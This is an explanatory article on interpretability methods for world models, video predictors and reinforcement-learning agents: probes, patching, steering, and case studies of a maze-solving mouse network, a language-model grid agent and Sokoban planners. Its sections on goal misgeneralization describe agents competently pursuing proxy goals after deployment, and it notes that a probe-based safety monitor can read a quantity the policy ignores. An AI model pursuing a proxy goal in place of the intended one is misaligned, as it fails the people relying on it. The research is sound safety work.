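# Interpreting world models and video predictors inside robots and other agents

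## World models, video predictors and the tools for reading them

A world model is a learned component of an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. Engineers use world models to test a robot's movements before it makes them, to train it without wearing out hardware, or to give it a compact description of what its camera sees. Video predictors, which forecast the next frames of a video, are closely related, and several recent robots build on them. Interpretability research on these systems examines a trained network to find out what its internal numbers represent, such as an object's position or the agent's goal.

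This research might reveal differences between agents that behavioural tests miss. Two agents can act identically in every test and still act differently in a situation the tests didn't cover, because training gave them different goals or different expectations about the world. An engineer who could read an agent's forecast before the agent acted would have a warning that records of past behaviour can't provide. The engineer would also need to show that the forecast affects what the agent does, which is harder than finding it in the network.

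### A robot, a cup and a table edge

A robot arm at a table, with a camera above it, has the task of pushing a cup onto a tray. At each moment $t$ the scene has a true state $s_t$, which includes the cup's exact position, its weight, how full it is, and the friction of the table. The robot receives only an observation $x_t$ (the camera image and its joint readings) and produces an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent sees the state through an incomplete observation.

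A policy is the part of an agent that maps the task and the observations so far to an action. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a_t \mid \text{history}, \text{task})$.

An agent can rarely choose well from a single image. The gripper may hide the cup, and one frame does not show whether the cup is still sliding. Many agents therefore condense their observations into a latent state, an internal vector that summarises them. Zhu warns against confusing this vector with the true state, since the two need not correspond one to one. Performance depends on whether an agent working from the latent state can do as well as one working from the full history, a property Zhu calls control sufficiency. A latent state could have this property and still omit the cup's colour, so researchers have to check whether it encodes the distance to the table edge rather than assume that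 it does.

The world model predicts the result of an action, such as where a cup will be if the gripper moves two centimetres left. It may predict the next image or only the next latent state. Some predictors take no action as input and learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot recordings. Such a predictor averages over whatever the people in its videos happened to do. It can show a cup sliding towards a tray without indicating which arm movement would make it slide. An inverse dynamics model can supply that movement, since it takes two successive observations and infers the action that led from one to the other.

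### Designs with a separate world model

Dreamer is the best-known recurrent design, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, three equations do the central work:

$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$
$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$
$$\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

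The network computes its memory, the vector $h_t$, from the previous memory, the previous representation and the last action. The encoder $q_\phi$ then uses the new image to sample $z_t$, a set of discrete codes describing the scene. The dynamics predictor $p_\phi$ predicts those codes from memory alone, giving $\hat z_t$. When the arm has just pushed the cup, $\hat z_t$ encodes the cup's expected position, while $z_t$ also incorporates the new camera image. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up Dreamer's latent state, from which other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the image.

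Training combines several losses. One penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. Another pulls the forecast distribution towards the encoder's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A third, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's distribution towards the forecast, which makes the codes easier to predict. Both divergence losses switch off below a small threshold, because the network could otherwise minimise them by removing information from $z_t$. The reconstruction loss also pushes the latent state to hold visual detail that the task may never need.

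Dreamer's policy, the actor, learns inside the world model, on imagined rollouts:

1. The program takes a stored real observation and computes $h$ and $z$ from it.
2. The actor samples an action from $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$.
3. The sequence model computes the next $h$, and the dynamics predictor samples $\hat z$ in place of the encoder, since no new image exists.
4. The reward and continuation networks score the result, and the loop returns to step 2, over a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

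A third network, the critic, estimates the value $v_t$ of each imagined state, so that rewards beyond the horizon count as well. Its training target runs backwards along the rollout:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big], \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the continuation flag, $\gamma = 0.997$ the discount on later rewards, and $\lambda$ a setting that balances the critic's estimate against the rest of the rollout. The actor raises the probability of actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate. The critic also trains on stored real experience, with a smaller loss weight, but the actor trains only on imagined rollouts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which also uses reinforcement learning inside the world model.

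Once training is over, Dreamer samples its actions directly from the actor. The memory and encoder keep running, but the world model does not roll out imagined futures before each action. A researcher can therefore extract a forecast from the world model that the actor may not have used when it chose its action. One variant, described in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024), does run imagined rollouts at decision time and uses them to adjust $h_t$ before the actor chooses.

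*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduces IRIS, which replaces the recurrent state with tokens. An encoder converts each frame into a fixed number of vectors and replaces each vector with the index of the nearest entry in a learned vocabulary. A transformer takes the tokens of past frames, interleaved with past actions, and predicts the next frame token by token, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into images, and the policy trains on those images. The policy does not receive the transformer's activations, so anything the transformer computes about a scene can reach the policy only through the decoded images and the reward.

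Squeezing a frame into a few tokens can lose small things, such as a pedestrian in the distance. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, avoid the squeeze with DIAMOND, which predicts pixels by diffusion. During training the program adds noise to the true next frame and the network learns to restore it from the noisy version, the past frames and the past actions:

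$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E\big[\lVert D_\theta(x^{\tau}_{t+1}, \tau, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2\big]$$

where $\tau$ marks how much noise there is. To generate a frame the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes. A separate network predicts reward and termination, and the policy again trains in imagination. DIAMOND has no compact latent state to read, so an investigator must choose a layer and also a denoising pass, and the answer can depend on both.

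Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, drop the pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hide parts of a video and train an encoder $E$ and a predictor $P$ to fill in the representation of the hidden parts:

$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\rVert_1$$

In this formula $x$ is the masked video, $y$ the complete one, and $\Delta_y$ marks the missing places. The target comes from $E_{\bar\theta}$, a slowly moving average of the encoder, and the operator $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the training signal from altering it. Without some such safeguard the encoder could map every input to the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and useless. Researchers speak of representation collapse. LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, handles the danger more directly. It has an encoder $z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(x_t)$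 and a predictor $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t)$, and it minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The added term projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a bell curve, so an encoder that maps every input to the same state gets a large penalty.

The basic V-JEPA 2 model does not take actions as input. For robot control, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot video paired with the arm's movements. The operator supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the cup on the tray. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts the latent state each would lead to, keeps those that end nearest the goal's latent state, and samples again around them. The robot executes the first action of the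 resulting sequence, and the planner searches again. LeWorldModel plans similarly. In these systems, unlike in Dreamer, the planner by construction uses the forecast to select the action. It remains open which part of the forecast determines the choice, because the distance to the goal combines differences in the cup, the arm and possibly the lighting. Since a JEPA has no image decoder, viewing the forecast also requires building an extra tool.

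### Agents without one, and robot policies that mix the two

A model-free agent learns from reward alone. Engineers might reward the arm each time the cup reaches the tray, without training any part of it to predict anything. Such an agent may still hold an implicit model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent fully observes its environment and comes within a set margin of the best possible performance across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model. A planner uses a model and a goal to work out a policy, and the proof reverses this by working out the model from the actions the agent chooses for different goals. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error of the original reconstruction shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the depth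 of planning the goals require. The later paper extends the result to hidden states and chance, and to less general agents.

The theorem does not cover an arm that only ever pushes one cup to one tray. Its reconstruction also works from the agent's choices, so it does not show where in the network a world model might be, or that the network runs anything like a simulation.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that usually start from a network pretrained on images and text. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two examples that Zhu discusses, represent movements as discrete tokens and learn by behaviour cloning, which trains the model to raise the probability of the action the human demonstrator took. Neither model has a component for predicting what will happen to the objects the robot handles.

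World action models (WAMs) add that job. They learn about the next observation and the action together, and elementary probability allows two ways of splitting the pair. Leaving out the history and the task, on which every term depends,

$$p(x_{t+1}, a_t) = \pi(a_t)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid a_t) = p(x_{t+1})\,p(a_t\mid x_{t+1})$$

The middle expression describes choosing an action and predicting its consequence, while the one on the right describes predicting a future and then finding the action that leads to it.

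Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, sort video-based world action models (WAMs) into four designs, which differ in what a person can inspect. In imagine-then-execute systems, a video model generates a video of, say, a cup arriving at a tray, and a separate module converts it into movements. A person can watch the plan, but errors in the video carry over into the movements. A second design needs less computation because it never finishes the video and instead passes the video model's intermediate features to the action module. Zhang and colleagues note that these features are harder to inspect and may not reveal whether the policy uses information about the future or only features that correlate with the task. Joint models generate video and actions in one network. A person can watch the video, but sharing a network does not prove that the movements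 depend on it. Finally, some policies predict video only during training, to shape their representations, and can discard the prediction branch before deployment. This last design fits awkwardly with Zhang and colleagues' definition of a WAM, which requires coupling at the time of action, but a definition based on training would cover all four.

### Probes, scores and controls

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a frozen network's activations. To look for the distance $y$ between cup and table edge, a researcher records the activation vector $u$ for many scenes in which the distance is known and fits a linear probe, $\hat y = w\cdot u + b$. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. Assran and colleagues evaluate their frozen encoder with a four-layer attentive probe, which learns which parts of the video to focus on. A stronger probe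 finds more, but if it needs several layers to extract the edge distance, it may be calculating the distance from other information in the activations.

For continuous quantities the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

computed on scenes kept out of the fitting, with $\bar y$ the average true value. A score of 1 means perfect reading, and 0 means no better than answering with the average every time. Nothing stops the score from going below zero. Take four test scenes with the cup 10, 10, 30 and 30 cm from the edge. The average is 20, so the denominator is $4 \times 10^2 = 400$. Suppose the researcher fitted the probe with the camera on the opposite side of the table, and it now reads 30, 30, 10 and 10. Each error is 20 cm, the numerator is 1,600, and $R^2 = 1 - 4 = -3$. Despite its name, the score is not the square of anything here.

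A high score needs a comparison before it means much. Three are common:

- The same probe on raw pixels. If it does as well there, the quantity was easy to read from the image and the network deserves no credit.
- The same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random layers pass on a surprising amount of their input, so only the margin over this baseline reflects training.
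- The same probe fitted to shuffled labels, with each scene given another scene's distance. The held-out score should fall to about zero or below. If it stays high, something is wrong with the procedure, such as identical frames in both the fitting and the test set.

All of these concern how far to believe the reading. None bears on whether the network does anything with the quantity.

### Interventions and sparse features

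To learn about use, researchers change activations and watch the output. Activation patching needs two runs, say a "clean" one with the cup near the edge and a "corrupted" one with the cup far from it. The researcher repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the clean run. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, score the effect by how much of the clean output $m$ comes back:

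$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They clip the result to between 0 and 1, which keeps charts tidy but hides patches that overshoot or push the output the wrong way.

Ablation removes a part, typically by setting its activations to zero, and measures what the network then does worse. Zero may be a value the network never meets in normal operation, and then the damage is weak evidence of the part's usual role. Substituting the average activation disturbs the network less. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations during a run, $u \leftarrow u + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction might come from a probe's weights, or from the difference between average activations near the edge and far from it. A fair test also steers with a random direction of the same length, because a large enough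 push in any direction will change what a robot does.

Probes and steering require the researcher to name a quantity in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without one. An SAE re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, by minimising

$$\lVert u - W_d f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1, \qquad f = \sigma_k(W_e u + b)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps the feature values $f$ small. The function $\sigma_k$ keeps only the $k$ largest values. The researcher then looks at the scenes that activate a feature most and names it, perhaps "cup near edge". That name is an interpretation of a correlation, so it needs to be tested by ablation or steering. It is also good practice to report how much of the original activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct, since the missing part may be what drives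 the arm.

With world models, unlike ordinary image classifiers, researchers can also measure how closely the latent states of an imagined rollout follow those of the real one, and how large the prediction error grows when something unexpected happens.

Until recently, researchers rewrote all these tools for each architecture. Challagundla and colleagues propose a common software interface, WorldModelLens. Each model needs four functions (encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state, draw a sample) and a list of which optional parts it has, such as an image decoder, a reward predictor, a continuation predictor, an actor or a critic. Analysis code refers to activations by name and time step, so the same patching code can in principle run on Dreamer, IRIS or a JEPA. The software can also replay a recorded episode with an edited activation and show how the model's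 forecast changes. The developers found that access points slow each step by about 12 per cent when idle, and that recording everything makes it nearly seven times slower.

The tool's developers label it alpha software and demonstrate it in depth only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions and predicts no rewards, so the functions that matter most for robots have been tried the least. Its list of supported models includes no diffusion world models or VLAs.

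### When a reading is correct and irrelevant

A toy controller shows how a perfect probe can mislead. Its latent state has two numbers, where $u_1$ is the gap between gripper and cup in centimetres and $u_2$ is the distance from cup to table edge divided by ten. The controller sets the length of its push to $a = 0.5\,u_1 + 0\cdot u_2$. A researcher fits the probe $\hat y = 10\,u_2$, which recovers the edge distance exactly even though that distance has no effect on the push.

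| Scene | Gap to cup (cm) | Distance to edge (cm) | Latent state | Probe reading (cm) | Push (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | (4, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | (8, 1) | 10 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 30 | (4, 3) | 30 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 30 | (8, 3) | 30 | 4 |

The probe makes no errors, so $R^2 = 1$. For patching, A is the clean run and D is the corrupted one. Copying $u_2$ from A into D changes the probe's reading from 30 to 10, but the push stays at 4 cm, so recovery is $(4-4)/(2-4) = 0$. Copying $u_1$ instead shortens the push to 2 cm, so recovery is 1. A safety monitor built on this probe would correctly report that the cup stood near the edge, but the arm would still push just as far.

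Real networks can encode information that their policies don't use. Dreamer's reconstruction loss trains it to encode the table edge because the edge takes up pixels in the image. A pretrained vision encoder makes thousands of distinctions that a cup-pushing policy doesn't need.

### Decodable, causally used, decisive

Information is decodable when a probe can recover it from the activations. The evidence is a probe score on held-out scenes that clearly beats the baselines above. In the toy controller, the edge distance meets this standard.

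A quantity is causally used when altering it inside the network changes the output in the predicted direction, and by more than a matched control alteration does. The edge distance fails this test and the gap to the cup passes. A negative result can mislead because the network may hold the same information in two places and use the copy that the researcher did not alter. A positive result can also mislead, because an edit large enough to put the network in a state it never normally reaches can change the output without revealing how the network ordinarily works.

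Information can affect an agent's action without deciding what the agent does. If the controller's rule were changed to $a = 0.5\,u_1 + 0.05\,u_2$, the edge distance would be causally used, but moving $u_2$ from 3 to 1 would shorten the push by only a tenth of a centimetre, which would rarely keep a cup from falling. To call information decisive, we should see that changing it alters whole episodes, for example by making the arm stop short of the edge where it would otherwise have pushed the cup off. This should hold across varied scenes in which other influences pull the opposite way. An effect on one predicted action or one frame of predicted video is not enough. The test has to run in the environment or a faithful simulator, because the camera delivers a new image after every step and the next encoding can overwrite the edit.

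## Locating a goal inside a maze-solving agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. They chose it because it sometimes pursues the wrong goal, and believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy. The agent is model-free, so it makes no forecasts, and researchers can inspect only the activations of its layers.

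### How training leaves the goal open

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. One of the agents played CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped it.

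Reward can't separate two goals that call for the same behaviour in nearly every training situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for a true goal ("go to the cheese") and a proxy ("go to the corner"). A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return on the true goal. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy meets this stopping criterion, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ there. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. For example, with $\alpha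 = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a corner-seeking policy loses at most 0.001 in training, well within the tolerance. If $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, it then loses more than 0.45 in deployment.

Their remedy is an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, meaning the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps supplying those levels. In their experiments, this made goal misgeneralization rarer but did not eliminate it. The method requires a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. Engineers who lack these need another way to find out which goal a network has learned.

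### Predicting the choice from outside

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It receives an image of the whole maze and has no memory. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which always lay in the top-right 5×5 squares. When Mini and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere, the mouse controlled by the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. Going to the corner could not have earned the full reward in training, since the cheese could lie on any free square of that region, so the network also had to learn something about cheese.

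To study the choice, the researchers kept only mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 such runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4 per cent of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors. It used three distances: from the cheese to the top-right square, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the project's first write-up, gives an example in which the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but, in another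 maze, would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals, and that the layout of the maze largely determines which one it pursues. But the regression can't show how many goals the network has, because a single rule that scored every destination by its distances and chose the highest score would be just as predictable.

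### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations are 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Zeroing that channel made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese and had no other visible effect. The team inspected the channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved with the cheese.

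They then tested these channels by activation patching, overwriting all eleven with values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the second maze's walls should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The changes in that 11 per cent suggest that the channels also carry something else. Cheese in a new place often calls for the same first step, so we should not expect moving it to change the action every time.

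A second comparison is less flattering. It averages the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But those channels disturbed the policy more than random ones even when the cheese hadn't moved, and Turner and colleagues say the results were weaker than Turner expected. This may be partly because averaging over the whole maze dilutes a large change at the one fork that matters.

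### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze, and it also worked on others.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed a normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path of $n$ steps:

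$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave the mouse an average probability of 0.647 per step of staying on the path, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. At those rates, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. It can deviate and still arrive, so it arrives more often than that, but the control is clearly partial.

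Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. That seems likely, but later layers may also respond less well to an isolated spike of +5.5 because real cheese produces nothing like it. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach, so the edit did not remove the agent's tendency to head for that corner.

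A later post on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), examines the last convolutional layer, where several channels stand for directions. When channel 121 is strongly active, the mouse goes up, and in mazes like those used in training, the cheese is almost always up too. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of the selected mazes, usually without finding the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, zeroing the channel raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 per cent. The experiment confirms that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it doesn't show that zeroing the channel repaired the agent's goal, because anything that weakens upward movement should help in these mazes.

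These findings make it hard to read a single goal from the network. Several parts of the network carry the cheese's position, so disabling one leaves the others working. The goals also depend on context, so finding the channels that mark the cheese is not enough to predict the mouse's route. The mouse failed to reach the cheese in 28.6 per cent of the mazes that offered a real choice. A prediction would also require knowing how strongly the corner attracts the mouse in that particular maze, and the team found no comparable set of channels for the corner.

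### A goal, or only an object?

All the evidence about the eleven channels is also consistent with them being a cheese detector. A commenter on the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation rather than as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a location that moves with the cheese. The channels meet that definition, since editing them attracts the mouse. But the definition leaves open whether anything in the network marks cheese as the goal, beyond the fixed connections that turn high activation at a location in channel 55 into movement.

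One experiment favours the object reading. The team computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese present minus the activations for the same maze without it, and subtracted it throughout a run. Over 100 mazes, this sharply reduced the probability of heading for the cheese. Subtracting random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent instead, so the effect doesn't come simply from disrupting the network. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and adding the vector did nothing. We would expect this if subtraction hides an object at one location, whereas removing a goal should work wherever the cheese is.

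A cleaner test would change the target and leave the objects alone. We could train a network on mazes that contain cheese and a coin, with a coloured border indicating which one earns the reward. A goal representation should change with the border but not with the target's location, while object representations should stay the same when the border changes. We could then copy the candidate activations from a cheese run into a coin run in a different maze. The mouse should go to the cheese in the second maze if the activations encode the goal, or to where the cheese lay in the first maze if they encode its position. This test can't be run on the original network, which was trained with only one object and receives no cue, but it can be run on robots that follow instructions.

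### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put two objects in one maze but study only the agents' behaviour. They trained agents on 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Of 108 agents, 12 had one training stage and 96 had a second stage with another target. A further 190 trained with distractor objects present. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a colour and shapes that had never been targets.

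Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, assuming that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

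Early goals also persisted after the training target changed. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

To explain this, they simulate training with a handful of numbers in place of a network of 4.8 million parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has value $\phi \cdot Sw$, where $w$ holds ten latent variables and the matrix $S$ sets how quickly each feature gains value and how features affect one another. Training on a target $\phi^{(g)}$ without distractors moves $w$ approximately to

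$$w' = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi^{(g)}\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi^{(g)}$$

where $\tau$ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their targets. Training thus adds only as much value as the target still lacks. Take $S$ as the identity matrix, $\tau = 1$ and all values zero at the start:

| Feature | After red diamond | Then after red cross | Red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
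| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the cross gains half the value it would have gained alone, and the diamond's value doesn't change.

With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object 87.71 per cent of the time. A version that used only the last training target was right 77.28 per cent of the time. Leaving out the third outcome, in which the agent reaches neither object, lowers these figures to 79.03 and 71.69 per cent. These scores come from the data used for fitting, but prediction error was barely higher on held-out training histories. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.10 per cent, so what an agent trained on matters much more than the order.

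The study covers one architecture, one training algorithm and at most two stages, with a single random seed per agent. The latent variables model the agents' behaviour, and nobody has looked for them in the agents' activations. A network could show orderly preferences without storing any scores.

### A language model on a grid

A language-model agent receives its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids from 7×7 to 15×15 and asked for one move at a time towards a goal square. The model moved less accurately on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

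Even with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Overall, 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal, and 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would make this behaviour similar to, but milder than, the mouse's attraction to the corner.

To look for an internal map, the study trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, the probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent at best on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1 per cent. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but blurred the walls. After reasoning,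 accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes suggests that the nonlinear probe may be computing part of the map itself rather than reading it from the activations, and the study includes no untrained-network baseline.

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. I'd discount that figure somewhat, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on a wrong map by chance.

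Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.49 per cent using those from after. For the first five moves together, the activations from before reasoning did better, at 7.3 per cent against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because real routes contain straight runs and seldom double back.

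The interventions mostly failed. On 7×7 grids, Arghal and colleagues made a second version of each problem by moving the agent or the goal, then copied activations between the two. Patching any one of three layers never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers together did change it, but that is close to replacing the input, so it doesn't test the decoded map specifically. Probes can decode the map and the plan from this model, but nobody has shown that the model uses them in the form the probes recover. The result probably differs from the mouse's because a transformer's later layers can draw on the original grid text again, so an edit at one layer leaves other copies of the information intact.

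## How a Sokoban agent stores and builds its plans

The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network mark a place but not a route to it. Researchers have found planned routes in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These agents are model-free, meaning nobody trained any part of them to predict the game. Their activations still encode pushes dozens of moves ahead, and changing those activations changes the route. For one agent, researchers have also traced much of the route-building to individual weights.

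### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is played on a walled grid. The player moves one square at a time and can push a box one square by moving into it if the square behind the box is free. A level ends when every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Solving Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every level. The levels in these studies have four boxes in an area of 8×8 squares.

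Both teams studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional version of the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Its memory is a stack of channels laid out like the board, and it updates every square by applying the same small filters (kernels) to the squares around it. This DRC has three layers of 32 channels each. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

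Engineers usually make an agent plan by building in a model. MuZero, for example, searches a tree of possible futures in a learned model before it moves. The DRC has no such component, yet it outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that giving the DRC six extra steps without moving raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and of hard levels from 42.8 to 49.7 per cent. A planner would behave this way, but so might a large collection of learned rules of thumb whose output settles over several passes, so telling the two apart requires examining the network's internals.

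### Probing for moves that have not happened yet

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. For every square of the board, they first probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

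The smallest probes were linear and read only the 32 activations at the square being classified, so each had 160 parameters. The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The team therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of separate scores for each of the five values, each accounting for both false alarms and misses. The scores below are averages of the published figures for each value.

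| Quantity and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's step, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Agent's step, 3×3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, 3×3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

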